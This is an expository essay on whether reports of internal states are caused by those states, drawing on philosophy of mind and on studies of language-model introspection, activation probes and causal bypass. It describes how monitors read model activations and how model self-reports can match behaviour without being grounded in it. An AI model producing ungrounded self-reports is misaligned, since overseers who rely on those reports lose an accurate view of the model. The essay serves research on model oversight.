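# Timing and causal relations between an internal state and the report of it

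## How a report can be related to the state it is about

A self-report is a statement, button press or rating about an internal state of the person or machine that produces it. A patient gives a self-report when she rates her pain seven out of ten, and so does a language model when it writes that it is unsure of an answer. Doctors and psychologists rely on self-reports because they have few other ways of learning what goes on in a mind. AI safety researchers have taken them up too, because a model that described its own workings correctly would be easier to oversee.

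The value of a report depends on how it comes about. On the causal account, a state of a mind or machine causes a separate, later event, the registration of the state, and the report follows from that registration. On the parallelist account, the state and its registration occur together and neither causes the other, either because one contains the other or because an earlier event causes both. "Parallelist" is a label for several positions that agree on this point, not the name of an established school. On the inferential account, people base their reports on behaviour, context and general theory, without access to the state.

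All of these accounts are consistent with reports usually being correct, but they differ on unusual cases. A thermometer remains accurate in unusual weather because the temperature moves the mercury, while a table of average temperatures for each date is accurate only in a typical year.

### Three times in one case

Suppose a colleague interrupts Anna four times in a meeting, and at the fourth interruption she becomes angry. Ten seconds later she realizes that she is angry, and a minute after that she whispers to her neighbour, "I'm angry." The anger is the target state, the internal state or event that the report is about. Her realization is the registration, the internal marking that the target state has occurred. The whisper is the report. The lag is the time between a target state and its registration or report. Here it is ten seconds for the registration and seventy seconds for the report.

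Only the whisper can be observed directly, and an observer with a stopwatch can time it to a fraction of a second. The observer might date the start of the anger from her pulse or a recording of her brain, but has no comparable way to date the registration. This accounts for much of the difficulty in measuring these lags.

Anger also lasts, so hers may still be going on when she registers it. In that case, she registers it after it starts but while she is still angry. Anyone who claims that a state and the awareness of it occur together therefore has to say whether the two start together or only overlap. A brief event, such as a word that flashes through the mind, leaves much less room for this ambiguity.

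The same division applies to machines. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, requires that a model has internally registered the fact about its own state "prior to or during" the production of the report, so that the information does not first appear in the report itself. This requirement separates registration from report but does not specify when registration occurs relative to the state.

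### The possible relations

Anna's anger may cause her report of it. Renero's *Modes of Introspective Access* takes Armstrong as the representative of this view. He held that when introspection is accurate, the state causes the awareness of it. But a state can also cause a report without any inner awareness. Anna might see her flushed face in a window and conclude that she is angry. Few people would say that she had introspected in this case, which is close to one in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010). Or she might blurt out the words in place of a growl, as a child learns to say "I'm in pain!" instead of "ow!".

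The anger may instead be part of the awareness of it. On this view, which philosophers call containment, the anger and the awareness are not two separate events, so neither causes the other.

Anger and the report of it may also have a common cause. The fourth interruption makes Anna angry and also reminds her that anybody would be angry after four interruptions. That thought leads her to say she is angry, so she would have said it even if a sedative had prevented the anger.

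A report can also affect the state it is about. Saying "I'm angry" may intensify the anger or relieve it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls such cases self-shaping. In its simplest example, a person says that she has a mental image of a pink elephant and forms the image as she speaks. Her report is true, even though she had no such image before she began speaking.

There may also be no link at all between the report and the state. Anna might whisper "I'm angry" to side with a friend, and happen to be angry about her train.

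These relations can hold together in one episode. For example, an interruption can cause the anger and part of the report, the anger can cause the rest, and the words can then intensify the anger. Renero similarly argues that the causal view complements its main rival, on which awareness of a state is direct and involves no causal step. The inferential account does not add a further relation. If Anna infers that she is angry from seeing her flushed face in the window, her anger still causes the report. If she infers it from the interruptions, they are a common source of the anger and the report. If she relies on a general belief about how meetings affect her, there may be no link between this anger and her report.

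### Conditions on introspection

Philosophers use the word "introspection" for only some of these relations and disagree about which. The Stanford Encyclopedia lists six conditions, and few philosophers would call a process introspection if it failed any of the three basic ones. The process must yield judgments about mental matters, it must do so for one's own mind only, and it must meet the temporal proximity condition. This last condition limits introspection to one's ongoing mental life, or the immediate past or even the immediate future. Anna can introspect that she is angry now, or that she has a vivid memory of being angry yesterday, but not that she was angry yesterday.

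The remaining conditions are more controversial. They require the process to be direct, to take some special effort, and to involve detection. For the process to involve detection, the state must exist before the process picks it up. The judgment must also depend on the state causally but not ontologically, meaning that the state helps produce the judgment but is not part of it. The encyclopedia's test case is a person who says in inner speech that she is saying a certain nonsense phrase in inner speech, without knowing beforehand how the phrase will end. What she says is true, and she knows it in a way nobody else can, but there was nothing to detect until she said it.

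If introspection detects a state, a little time presumably passes between the state and the judgment. This suggests, but according to the encyclopedia does not strictly imply, that introspection reaches only the immediate past. If the judgment contains or creates the state, its target is more naturally the present. A writer who includes detection in the definition of introspection has therefore decided much of the dispute between the causal and parallelist accounts before looking at any evidence. Using the word "report" avoids this because the word does not assume detection.

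Most recent work on language models includes a causal requirement in the definition of introspection. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) requires a causal chain from the reported state to the report. Lindsey requires what he calls grounding, which means that the description causally depends on the thing described. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) restates this as the condition that changing the property would change the report. The causal requirement is reasonable for a machine that one hopes to trust, but it means that a model whose reports were always right would not count as introspecting if the reported states didn't cause them.

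### Why agreement cannot decide

Counting how often reports are correct does not show how they are related to the state, because a high rate of agreement is compatible with every relation on the list, including no relation at all. If Anna is calm in 95 meetings out of 100 and always says that she is calm, her reports are correct 95% of the time but give no information about which meetings were the ones in which she was not calm. Lindsey gives an example from language models. A model may correctly describe itself as a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, because it learned to write that sentence in training, without inspecting its own architecture.

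A stricter observer would require correlation, so that the report is "angry" more often when Anna is angry than when she is not. This rules out the constant answer but not much else. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020) explains the principle that if two events are correlated, then the first causes the second, the second causes the first, or an earlier event causes both. The standard example is a barometer, whose mercury reliably falls before a storm. A drop in air pressure causes both the fall and the storm, so the fall does not cause the storm even though it comes first.

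The principle must be restricted to distinct events. Suppose a dart lands at random on a board with a small circle drawn inside a larger one. Whenever it lands in the small circle, it also lands in the large one, but neither landing causes the other because they are the same landing. If a state is part of its registration, the two correlate in the same way. So a correlation between state and report does not rule out causation, containment, a common source or feedback.

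Two imaginary machines make the point with numbers. Each has an internal state that is either heads or tails, and each prints a report of it. In machine A the state is heads or tails with equal chance, and the report copies the state with 95% accuracy. In machine B a hidden fair coin comes first, and the state and the report each copy the coin, independently, with 97.4% accuracy. In B, state and report agree when both copies are right or both are wrong:

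0.974 × 0.974 + 0.026 × 0.026 ≈ 0.949

Machine B's reports thus match its state about 95% of the time, as machine A's do. If copying is 97.434% accurate, the figure is almost exactly 95%, and each combination of state and report occurs as often in B as in A. Observing more states and reports therefore won't distinguish the two machines. Measuring their timing won't either, because an engineer can build B so that the state copies the coin after one second and the report copies it after two. B's state will then always come before its report, as in A.

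An intervention does separate the two machines. To intervene is to set a state from outside, so that its effects can be distinguished from mere correlation. If someone sets machine A's state to heads or tails, the report still matches it 95% of the time. If someone does the same in machine B, agreement falls to 50%, because the report still follows the coin, which the intervention doesn't affect.

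The other way to expose machine B is to find the coin. When the coin shows heads, B reports heads 97.4% of the time whatever the state is, so once the coin is known, knowing the state does not help predict the report. In a mind or a large model, the equivalent of the coin may be any of many earlier events, and researchers rarely know where to look.

Interventions sort most of the other relations as well:

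| Relation | Set the state: does the report follow? | Force the report: does the state follow? |
|---|---|---|
| State causes report | Yes | No |
| State is part of its registration | Yes | No |
| Common source | No | No |
| Report changes state | No | Yes |
| No link | No | No |

If a state and its report have a common source or no link at all, intervening on the state leaves the report unchanged. Observation can distinguish these two cases before any intervention, because of the two, only a common source makes the state and report correlate. It is harder to distinguish a state that causes its report from one that is part of it, because changing the state changes the report in both cases. A lag between the state and its registration, or a registration that occurs without the state, could distinguish them, since neither is possible if the state is part of the report.

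### The order of computation in a language model

Researchers can read and set a language model's internal states directly, unlike a person's, and they know part of the causal order from its design. The model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It has a stack of layers, and each layer computes a new list of numbers for each token from the lists below. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation, and a run through the whole stack is called a forward pass. At the top of the stack, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a sampling step picks one and adds it to the text for the next pass.

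Within a layer, an operation called attention brings in information from other tokens. In models that generate text it works only backwards, since, as *Transformers are Multi-State RNNs* (2024) explains, they mask out everything later than the current token. Tirosh, Amos and Geva (2026), in *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision*, state the resulting rule compactly. Write h(i, ℓ) for the activation at token i after layer ℓ. A single step can carry information

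from h(i, ℓ) to h(j, ℓ + 1), only where j ≥ i.

Every such step goes up by one layer, and none goes back to an earlier token. Through any number of these steps, an activation can therefore affect only higher layers, at the same or later tokens. In a model with 32 layers, for example, an activation at layer 20 of token 50 can affect layers 21 to 32 at token 50 and at every later token. It cannot affect layer 10 of token 51 or any layer of token 49.

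Information from the upper layers can reach the lower layers only through the sampled token. Activity in the top layers at token 50 helps determine token 51, which enters at the bottom, where every layer can process it. Tirosh and colleagues calculate that one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits, so this channel is very narrow. The activations of earlier tokens stay in a cache, but Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Full-bandwidth Transformer* that a state produced at one layer is available only to the layers above it.

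A model's verbal report consists of tokens, each sampled from the output of its final layer. A report on a present or past activation therefore comes after that activation, even if both belong to the same forward pass. The report can change later activations but not the ones it describes.

The order holds for each token separately, so in a report of ten words, the activation that matters may arise at the sixth, after the report has begun. The order is also one of dependence, which may differ from the order in time. While a model reads a prompt, it computes each layer for all the prompt's tokens at once, so the fiftieth token reaches layer 3 at the same moment as the tenth.

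The restriction on layers comes from the standard design. Wang and colleagues trained billion-parameter models in which the top activation at one token feeds into the bottom of the stack at the next, and Tirosh and colleagues' models pass down a summary of their predictions in a similar way. In such models, a deep state can reach a shallow layer without first being reduced to a single word, though later tokens still cannot affect earlier ones. *Turbo Connection* (2026), which also adds downward connections, runs them from one token to the next, because a connection from a token's high layers to its own low layers would be circular unless the model ran those layers again.

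Researchers can also monitor a model's activations instead of relying on its words. An activation monitor is a small classifier, often called a probe, that reads activations while the model runs. In the simplest design, it multiplies each number in an activation by a weight, adds up the products and raises a warning when the sum passes a threshold. Its builders fit the weights beforehand on labelled examples. A monitor that reads a middle layer can produce its result before the model generates the next token. The lead time is the time between the warning and the act it warns of. The activation causes the reading by construction, but it is uncertain whether that activation is the state of interest or only something that accompanies it.

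### What the order leaves open

The order of computation determines which events could have caused a report, but not which of them did. A prompt about an insult may produce an activation pattern for anger at layer 20. The word "angry" in the report may then come from that pattern, or from the word "insult" through a path that bypasses the pattern. Both paths run up through the layers and forward through the tokens, so the order of computation allows either. Machine B presents the same problem, with the coin in the role of the prompt.

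Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, found the problem in language models they trained to report single internal quantities, such as the output of one artificial neuron at a given token or the weight that one attention unit gives to a token. After ordinary training, on examples of the correct answer, the reports correlated highly with the natural values. But when the researchers replaced those values by hand, reports of quantities in late layers were no better than chance at any token but the last. Reports did better for early layers at tokens close to the request for the report, where their correlation with the values set by hand reached 0.86.

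The pattern fits the order of computation, because an activation in a high layer has few layers above it to carry it to a later token, and one in the top layer has none. The reports still matched the natural values, so the models must have worked those values out from the text that produced them. When Tang and colleagues also set values at random during training and rewarded reports of the set value, most of the failures disappeared, though the skill did not extend to neurons or layers absent from the training. So the same model can behave like machine A or machine B, depending on where the state is and how the model learned to report it.

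Setting a state by hand is not an infallible test either. Morris and Plunkett (2025), in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, warn that the intervention may affect the report without acting through the state. If researchers train a model to take risks and it then describes itself as a risk-taker, the description may come from the new disposition, or the two may be, in a phrase they quote from Betley and colleagues, "two different effects of the same training data." They see less danger of this in concept injection, in which researchers add the activation pattern of a concept to a running model and ask it what it notices, though they concede in a later note that this method may have the same problem. A report that does depend on the state could also fail the test, because, as Tang and colleagues acknowledge, other parts of a network sometimes compensate for a changed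 component.

Even when the cause of a report is well traced, it can be unclear what the report is about. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) trained a model to choose between products on behalf of 100 fictitious characters, whose preferences the training text never spelled out, and then asked it in a separate conversation how strong those preferences were. Early in training, the preferences revealed by the model's choices already had a correlation of 0.82 with the intended ones, but the preferences it stated had a correlation of only 0.25 with the revealed ones. Later in training, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83. The researchers then estimated which components contributed to choosing and which to reporting. In 32 pairs of models, the overlap between the two sets of contributions averaged 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the inaccurate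 ones, on a scale where identical patterns score 1.

Atkinson and colleagues count a shared cause of report and behaviour as evidence that the report is grounded. That is fair if the report is about the preference, since the stored preference then produces the report. If the report is about the act of choosing, the preference is a common cause of both. It produces the choice and, separately, the report, so a fault in the choosing could leave the report unchanged.

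## The causal account, on which the state produces the awareness of it

On the causal account, people learn about their own states much as they learn about the things around them. For example, a listener hears a bell a moment after it rings, but she may miss it if she is distracted, or mistake it for a different bell. The oldest well-known objection to this comparison is that nobody can observe their own mind at work. On the usual answer to this objection, the awareness comes later than the state.

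### Comte's objection and the answer from memory

The French philosopher Auguste Comte argued in 1830 that nobody can observe their own reasoning. James quotes the argument at length in *The Principles of Psychology*. Comte held that an observer has to be separate from what he observes, but the organ that would observe a person's reasoning is the same one that does the reasoning. "The thinker cannot divide himself into two," he wrote. If the person stops reasoning in order to observe it, there is no reasoning left to observe. Comte made a partial exception for the passions, which he assigned to other organs, but he thought that a strong passion prevents a person from observing it.

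John Stuart Mill answered that people can attend to more than one thing at a time, though less well to each. He added that they can examine a thought through memory just after it has occurred, while the impression is fresh, and he believed that most of our best knowledge of our own thinking comes this way.

James agreed with Comte that a feeling cannot be observed as it occurs, and with Mill that it can be observed in memory. He held that a feeling must be past before anyone can name or judge it. He applied this even to "I feel tired," where the speaker seems to feel the tiredness and observe it at once. On his account, someone who says this is, at that instant, in the state of saying it. The tiredness she describes belongs to the instant before, and naming it has already weakened it a little.

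James did not measure this gap, and his claim covers only naming and judging. He accepted that people also feel their feelings as they happen, as babies do. A parallelist could therefore agree with him about every judgment and still hold that a feeling includes some awareness of itself.

Comte's argument depends on the premise that the organ observing and the organ observed are the same. If the brain has many parts, one part can record another's activity as it happens.

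### Armstrong's self-scanner

In *A Materialist Theory of the Mind*, David Armstrong (1968) describes introspection as a "self-scanning process in the brain", in which one state causes a belief about another. He thought that purposeful thinking would be impossible without it, because someone doing a calculation in her head has to know which stage she has reached to know what to do next. This awareness does not require words. Armstrong found it plausible that animals and young children are aware of their pains, which would mean that they register pains they cannot report.

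He insisted that the scanning state and the scanned state are always distinct. A mental state cannot be aware of itself, he wrote, "any more than a man can eat himself up". A second scanner could scan the first, and a third the second, but a finite brain must contain a last scanner that nothing scans.

This separation is the basis of the distinct existences argument. As Barz states it, a mental state is distinct from the belief that one is in it, so either can occur without the other, and error is always possible. Armstrong was arguing against the doctrine that introspective knowledge is incorrigible. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he used "incorrigible" to mean that a person's sincere report could not be mistaken. His example of an error is a person whose fear makes her believe that she is angry. The fear causes her awareness, but she misidentifies the emotion.

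Armstrong also argued from the time it takes to speak. A person who begins to say "I am in pain now" cannot be certain that the pain will last until the end of the sentence, and by the end she relies on memory for how it began. The whole sentence is therefore never beyond doubt at any one moment. This is a good argument about spoken reports, but it leaves open whether a silent, momentary awareness could be infallible.

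The distinct existences argument is open to doubt, because two things can be distinct and still be logically connected. Anna and her mother are two people, but no woman could be Anna's mother if Anna had never existed. Similarly, a belief might be distinct from a pain and yet count as awareness of pain only if the pain exists. Armstrong can answer that the woman could have lived without having a daughter, and that the brain state that constitutes the belief could have occurred without the pain. His opponents deny the claim about the brain state. *Introspection and Distinctness* points out that Armstrong defended self-scanning by arguing that the two states are distinct, that his critic Sydney Shoemaker attacked it by arguing that they are not, and that the relevant sense of "distinct" is notoriously hard to define. The argument therefore does more to state the causal account's claim than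 to prove it.

Armstrong uses the word "Parallelist" once in this discussion, when he remarks that if introspection requires a state to bring about the awareness of it, then no "Parallelist doctrine of the mind" can explain how people are aware of their states. He does not define the word there, but he probably means the older doctrine that mental and bodily events run side by side without affecting each other. A defender of the parallelist account of self-monitoring would deny that introspection requires the state to bring about the awareness.

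Armstrong was more careful about what would show that someone registers anger as anger. Suppose a person presses a button that lights a red lamp whenever she is angry, and at no other time. This shows that she can tell one condition from another, but she may have no idea what the condition is, so Armstrong does not count even a perfectly reliable signal as enough for awareness of the state. She must also be able to tell angry behaviour from other behaviour, in herself and in others, and act on the connection between that behaviour and her condition, for instance by putting her head in cold water when she is angry.

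William Lycan developed the idea of an inner scanner into a theory of inner attention, most fully in a 1996 book. On his view, the brain has attention mechanisms that pass on and coordinate information about its own processes, and a mental state is conscious when such a mechanism is directed at it. Since attention is selective, this helps to explain why people are aware of some of their states but not others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lycan concedes that the comparison with the senses has limits, since seeing red has a distinctive quality but noticing that one sees red does not add a second one.

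### The Monitoring Mechanism

Armstrong and Lycan say little about what a scanner does from one step to the next. Nichols and Stich, in *Reading One's Own Mind*, are much more specific. They assume that to want something is to have a representation of it stored in the way that desires are stored, or, in their shorthand, in the Desire Box. Beliefs are in the Belief Box. If a person wants it to be sunny tomorrow, the Monitoring Mechanism makes her aware of the desire in three steps:

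1. It copies the representation "it will be sunny tomorrow" from the Desire Box.
2. It inserts the copy into the frame "I desire that ___".
3. It places the result in the Belief Box.

She now believes that she desires that it will be sunny tomorrow. For a belief, the mechanism uses the frame "I believe that ___" instead. The original state remains, so the state and the belief about it are two separate representations, the second made from the first. Copying also explains why people are usually right about the content of their thoughts, since a copy takes its content from the original.

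The mechanism only detects states. Nichols and Stich think people explain and predict their own states using the same general theory of minds that they apply to everyone else. This is how Nichols and Stich account for Nisbett and Wilson's evidence that people misjudge the causes of their own behaviour.

Their main argument for the mechanism is that people can give detailed and accurate reports of what they are thinking while sitting still and showing almost no behaviour. They cite an experiment by Hamilton and Sanford in which people saw two letters, such as R and P, and judged whether they were in alphabetical order. Afterwards, people reported having run through a stretch of the alphabet, and the time they had taken correlated with the number of letters in that stretch. It is hard to see how they could have worked this out by watching their own behaviour. But we would also expect this result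 if silently reciting the letters already included being aware of them, so it is evidence against the inferential account but does not favour a monitor over containment.

Nichols and Stich find more specific support in autism and schizophrenia. They argue that autistic people often do badly on tests that require a theory of other minds but describe their own states in autobiographies, while people with schizophrenia theorize well about minds but may fail to recognize their own actions or thoughts. If each ability can fail without the other, there are probably two mechanisms. But Frith and Happé, whom Nichols and Stich quote, suggest that autistic people may know as little about their own minds as about anyone else's. An autobiography is also weak evidence that its author can monitor mental states as they occur, because the author has had years to reflect on and discuss the events.

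The account also leaves largely unexplained how people introspect pains and experiences of colour, which are philosophers' usual examples of introspection. The Monitoring Mechanism copies states whose content can be put in a sentence, and Nichols and Stich doubt that a sentence can fully capture a visual experience. They tentatively propose a separate mechanism for perceptual states but say they have no idea how to describe its workings.

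Alvin Goldman's objection applies even to the simplest cases. A person can believe that it will be sunny tomorrow, want it to be sunny or imagine that it will be. The content is the same each time, so copying it does not determine whether the mechanism should report a belief, a desire or something imagined. On a common view in philosophy, a state is a desire because of what tends to cause it and what it tends to do, and Goldman argues that a simple mechanism could not detect these facts. Copying also does not explain how people know how strongly they want something.

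One could reply that the mechanism doesn't need to discern anything. If it has a separate line to the Desire Box, it can attach "I desire that" to whatever arrives on that line, as a fire alarm panel shows which room is burning without examining the fire. But Nichols and Stich say that a box is not a place in the brain. It stands for a group of states with similar causes and effects, which may be scattered across the brain. The reply therefore works only if the brain marks its desires in some further way that a simple mechanism could detect.

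Goldman's own proposal, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that a person attends to one of her states and recognizes its general type, as she might recognize an object as a chair. She can also classify some other properties, such as how confident a belief is. She cannot have a ready-made category for every possible content, so she reuses the state's content in her judgment about it, much as Nichols and Stich suggest. Visual experiences first have to be translated into the format of beliefs. This proposal fills the gap in the copying account, but recognition also has to depend on some feature of the state. Nichols and Stich dismissed Goldman's earlier suggestion, that people recognize their mental states by how they feel, as "singularly implausible".

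### Was the state conscious during the lag?

Armstrong compares unconscious mental states to things that nobody perceives, so on his theory a state is conscious only while the person is aware of it. David Rosenthal's higher-order thought theory has the same consequence. It holds that a mental state is conscious when the person has a roughly simultaneous thought that she is in that state, as long as the thought does not seem to her to be based on inference. Rosenthal does not require the state to cause the thought, but his theory faces a puzzle whenever the thought comes after the state.

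Suppose a pain begins at noon and the thought about it arrives three tenths of a second later. If the pain is conscious during that interval, a state can be conscious without a thought about it, and the theory is wrong. If the pain is not conscious during that interval, the person has a pain that she does not feel, which many people regard as a contradiction. If the thought makes the earlier part of the pain conscious, the thought changes the past.

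Rosenthal accepts unfelt pains because he thinks sensations can occur without being conscious. He thinks a sensation becomes conscious through its relation to a thought, somewhat as a woman becomes an aunt when her sister gives birth. He also thinks the thought determines how the person's mental life seems to her. If it represents the pain as having begun at noon, it will seem to her that she has felt it since noon. His answer is therefore consistent, but nobody could detect the period when the pain was unconscious by asking her.

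Brief states, such as a word that flashes through the mind, are harder for the causal account to explain. The state may end before any thought about it occurs, leaving nothing to become conscious. Rosenthal allows that a higher-order thought can occur without the state it is about, and says that to the person this is just like being in the state. Ned Block objected that there would then be a conscious experience but no conscious state.

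The causal account of reports does not depend on settling this. A thought about an event that has just ended can be correct, as James assumed in his example of tiredness. The difficulty arises only if someone also uses the later thought to explain why the earlier state was conscious. A philosopher can hold that the pain was conscious from the start and that the person's judgment about it came three tenths of a second later.

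People often have the impression that they are aware of a thought while they are thinking it. Macdonald (2014), in *In My 'Mind's Eye'*, defends a causal view that allows for this. In one of her examples, a driver suddenly realizes that she has been going over the day's job interview instead of watching the road. The thoughts came first, attracted her attention, and so caused the realization. Macdonald compares this with hearing a melody. The first note is over by the time the listener hears it as part of the melody, but the listener experiences the whole phrase as present. What people call the present is a short interval, long enough for a thought and then an awareness of the thought. If Macdonald is right, an impression that the two occur together is poor evidence that they do, because a short enough lag would go unnoticed.

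### Shoemaker's argument from self-blindness

From the late 1980s on, Shoemaker argued that the causal account allows for self-blind people, and that such people could not exist. A self-blind person would be rational and intelligent, would understand what beliefs and pains are, and would have them, but she could learn about her own only from her behaviour, as an onlooker would. If mental states are connected to the awareness of them only by a causal link, that link could be missing, as the link between eye and brain is in some blind people.

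For beliefs, Shoemaker imagines a man called George, who believes that it is raining but has no inner access to this belief. Being rational, George can see that "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" would be absurd to say, even though both halves could be true. So when someone asks him whether he believes that it is raining, he considers whether it is raining and answers yes. He will say "I believe" whenever other people would, and will act as they do. Shoemaker concludes that there is no good reason to deny that George knows what he believes, and so that George isn't self-blind.

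A person in pain takes a painkiller or sees a doctor because she believes that she is in pain and wants it to stop. A rational person without that belief would not have this reason to seek relief. But a state that never gave a rational person a reason to seek relief would hardly be pain. Shoemaker inferred that, in a rational being, the state and the belief about it cannot in general exist separately. He explained this by supposing that the brain processes underlying them overlap.

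One reply is that George's behaviour shows only that he would pass for someone with self-knowledge, since he might say the right words without having any beliefs about his beliefs. But even if George knows his own mind, his answers depend causally on his beliefs. He says that he believes it is raining because he believes it is raining, and if someone changed that belief, he would give a different answer. The example is therefore a much stronger objection to the need for a scanner than to causation.

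Armstrong can also agree that no thinker could be self-blind about all of its mental states, since his own theory makes self-awareness a requirement of purposeful thought. A heating system can't hold a room at a set temperature without a thermometer, but the temperature still causes the reading, and a single reading can be wrong. *Armstrong's Just-so Story about Consciousness* argues that this requirement creates a difficulty for him. If rational thought requires awareness of one's thoughts, that awareness begins to look like a condition of being rational, which is a leading idea among opponents of self-scanning. It seems Armstrong can accept this, because a requirement on the whole system does not make any one state identical with, or part of, the awareness of it.

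Defenders of the causal view also point to ordinary mistakes. Macdonald thinks that a person wondering whether Cologne is on the Seine could mistakenly believe she is wondering whether it is on the Rhine, without being irrational. Macdonald also cites a separate reply to the self-blindness argument by Christopher Peacocke. Shoemaker can accept such mistakes, because his argument is aimed at wholesale blindness. It gives little guidance on how often, or in what circumstances, particular reports go wrong.

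### Predictions

The causal account first predicts a lag between the state and its registration. It doesn't specify the length of the lag, so a failure to find one may only mean that the measurement was too coarse. Finding that registration regularly came before the state would be a much more serious problem. Schwitzgebel (2011), in *Introspection, What?*, doubts that there is always a single event to time. When he judges his visual experience of a tree, he draws on the look of the tree, what he knows about leaves, and what happens when he crosses his eyes, and these influence one another in loops. He therefore resists describing introspection as a separate process that follows perception. His objection still allows for causes, but if he is right, researchers looking for a single lag may find several, or no clearly defined lag.

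The second prediction is that people will make three kinds of error. They may fail to register a state, register one that isn't there, or mistake one kind of state for another, as in Armstrong's case of fear and anger. The rate of error should also depend on the conditions for detection. Jorge Morales, whose account the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes, models introspection on the detection of faint signals. On his account, people normally judge strong experiences more accurately than weak ones. A containment view gives less reason to expect this pattern, because awareness would include a faint experience as surely as a strong one.

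The third prediction is that changing the state changes the report, but the effect depends on when the state changes. Anna realized that she was angry after ten seconds and whispered it a minute later. Suppose that a drug could end her anger instantly. If it acted after five seconds, she would not notice the anger and would have no reason to whisper, even though her colleague had interrupted her just as often. If it acted after thirty seconds, she would already believe that she was angry, and the belief could outlast the anger long enough for her to whisper it. If her anger were part of her awareness of it, the awareness would have to stop when the anger did. Even then, she might still whisper from memory, so her whisper alone would not show which account is correct.

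## The parallelist account, on which state and awareness occur together

Someone who hears a bell seems to know straight away that she is hearing it. On the parallelist account, there is no lag between the hearing and the awareness of it, whereas on the causal account there is a short lag that she doesn't notice. The parallelist account comes in two forms. In the first, the state and the awareness overlap, or one contains the other, so they are not fully separate events. In the second, they belong to two separate series of events that run in step, like unconnected clocks that keep the same time.

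### One act with two objects

Franz Brentano gave the best-known modern version of the first form in *Psychology from an Empirical Standpoint* (1874). He held that the act of hearing a tone has two objects. The tone is the primary object, and the hearing itself is the secondary one. There is only one act, so the hearing and the awareness of it occur at the same time.

Brentano's main argument was that the alternative leads to an infinite regress. He thought that every mental act is conscious. If the awareness of hearing a tone were a second act, it would therefore require a third, the third a fourth, and so on. Armstrong avoids the regress because he accepts unconscious mental states, so his last scanner does not itself have to be scanned.

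Brentano agreed with much of Comte's objection to self-observation. He thought that inner perception occurs simultaneously with every mental act but is not an act of attention. He distinguished it from inner observation, in which a person turns her attention to the mental act. He would say that if Anna tried to observe her anger, it would already have cooled a little. He therefore also thought that careful study of one's own mind depends on memory.

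Indian philosophers had debated the same question more than a thousand years earlier. Dignaga, a Buddhist logician of the fifth and sixth centuries, held that a cognition reveals itself as it occurs. Defenders of this view compared a cognition to a lamp, which lights up itself as well as the room. Dignaga based his argument on the fact that someone who remembers a blue cloth also remembers seeing it. People remember only what they have experienced, so she must have experienced the seeing as well as the cloth. If experiencing the seeing had taken a second cognition, she could remember that one too, which would have required a third, and so on. Dharmakirti, who developed Dignaga's system in about the seventh century, added that nobody ever apprehends blue without apprehending the awareness of blue, and concluded that the two are not distinct.

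The Nyaya school, a Hindu tradition known for its work on logic and knowledge, held that a person becomes aware of one cognition through a later one. A person first sees a pot, and her inner sense then produces the cognition "I see a pot". The school avoided an infinite regress by denying that a person has to be aware of every cognition. Seeing the pot can guide her hand to it even if she never notices that she sees it. When she does notice, the second cognition gives her something to remember.

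Neither Buddhist argument is decisive. A person who remembers the cloth vividly might infer that she saw it. If blue and the awareness of blue always occur together, one may still cause the other so quickly that nobody notices the gap.

### Which contains which

Tyler Burge's 1988 version of containment applies to thoughts. If Anna judges that she is thinking of a banana, she thinks of a banana in making the judgment. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the judgment cannot be false because it contains the thought it is about. Burge later extended the idea to certain judgments about judgments, such as "I judge, herewith, that there are physical entities", which a person makes true by making the judgment.

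This guarantee covers only the instant in which the judgment is made. Suppose that Anna has been thinking of a banana for a minute before she judges that she is. Her judgment is true because it contains the thought of a banana, so it would be equally true if she had been thinking of a pear until that moment. It therefore need not depend on her earlier thoughts. The guarantee also fails for most other states, since Anna cannot become angry just by judging that she is.

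Sydney Shoemaker, who devised the self-blindness argument, wanted a kind of containment that would also cover pains and ordinary beliefs, and he located it in the brain. The core realization of a pain is the fairly narrow brain activity that underlies it. That activity is a pain partly because of its place in a wider network of causes and effects, and it would not be a pain in isolation. The core and the network together make up the total realization. Shoemaker speculated that the total realization of a pain might be a subset of the total realization of the belief that one is in pain. If so, nobody could have the belief without the pain, because whatever realized the belief would also realize the pain.

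This proposal is hard to test by timing. The two cores could lie in different parts of the brain and become active at different times. If an experimenter found the core activity for a pain, and then the core activity for the belief three tenths of a second later, this would not refute Shoemaker, because his claim is about the total realizations. To test that claim, the experimenter would need a way to tell where a total realization begins and ends.

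Chalmers (2003), in *The Content and Epistemology of Phenomenal Belief*, argues that an experience can be part of a concept. He uses Frank Jackson's story of Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour vision but has never seen colours. When Mary first sees something red, she attends to the experience and forms a concept of its quality, which Chalmers calls R. He then imagines Inverted Mary, who is physically identical to Mary but to whom red things look the way green things would look to Mary. Inverted Mary forms a different concept, and since the two women do not differ physically, Chalmers concludes that the experience itself helps make up the concept.

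Chalmers calls R a direct phenomenal concept. A person forms a direct phenomenal belief when she applies such a concept to the experience it came from, as when Mary thinks "this experience is R". He notes that many experiences seem to pass without any belief about them. His argument assumes that Inverted Mary is at least conceivable, which some materialists deny.

Burge, Shoemaker and Chalmers all place the state inside the awareness, but Kriegel (2007), in *The Same-Order Monitoring Theory of Consciousness*, thinks it more natural to place the awareness inside the state. He compares this with being glad that the weather is nice. Being glad requires believing that the weather is nice, but the belief is part of the gladness and not an extra mental act. Similarly, an experience of blue might include an awareness of that experience. In the strongest version, the state and the awareness are identical,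 and the state represents itself. Kriegel attributes this version to Brentano and probably to Aristotle.

He also identifies its main difficulty. Attempts to explain representation scientifically usually require the thing represented to cause the representation, as a tree causes the perception of it. But a state cannot cause itself, and Kriegel thinks it cannot cause a built-in part of itself either. One solution is to divide the conscious state into two parts, one of which causes the other and is represented by it. As Kriegel admits, though, this may differ only in words from the theories he is trying to replace. It treats what Armstrong calls a state and a scan of it as two parts of a single state. If one part causes the other, there could also be a lag between them.

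The direction of containment affects which errors and lags are possible:

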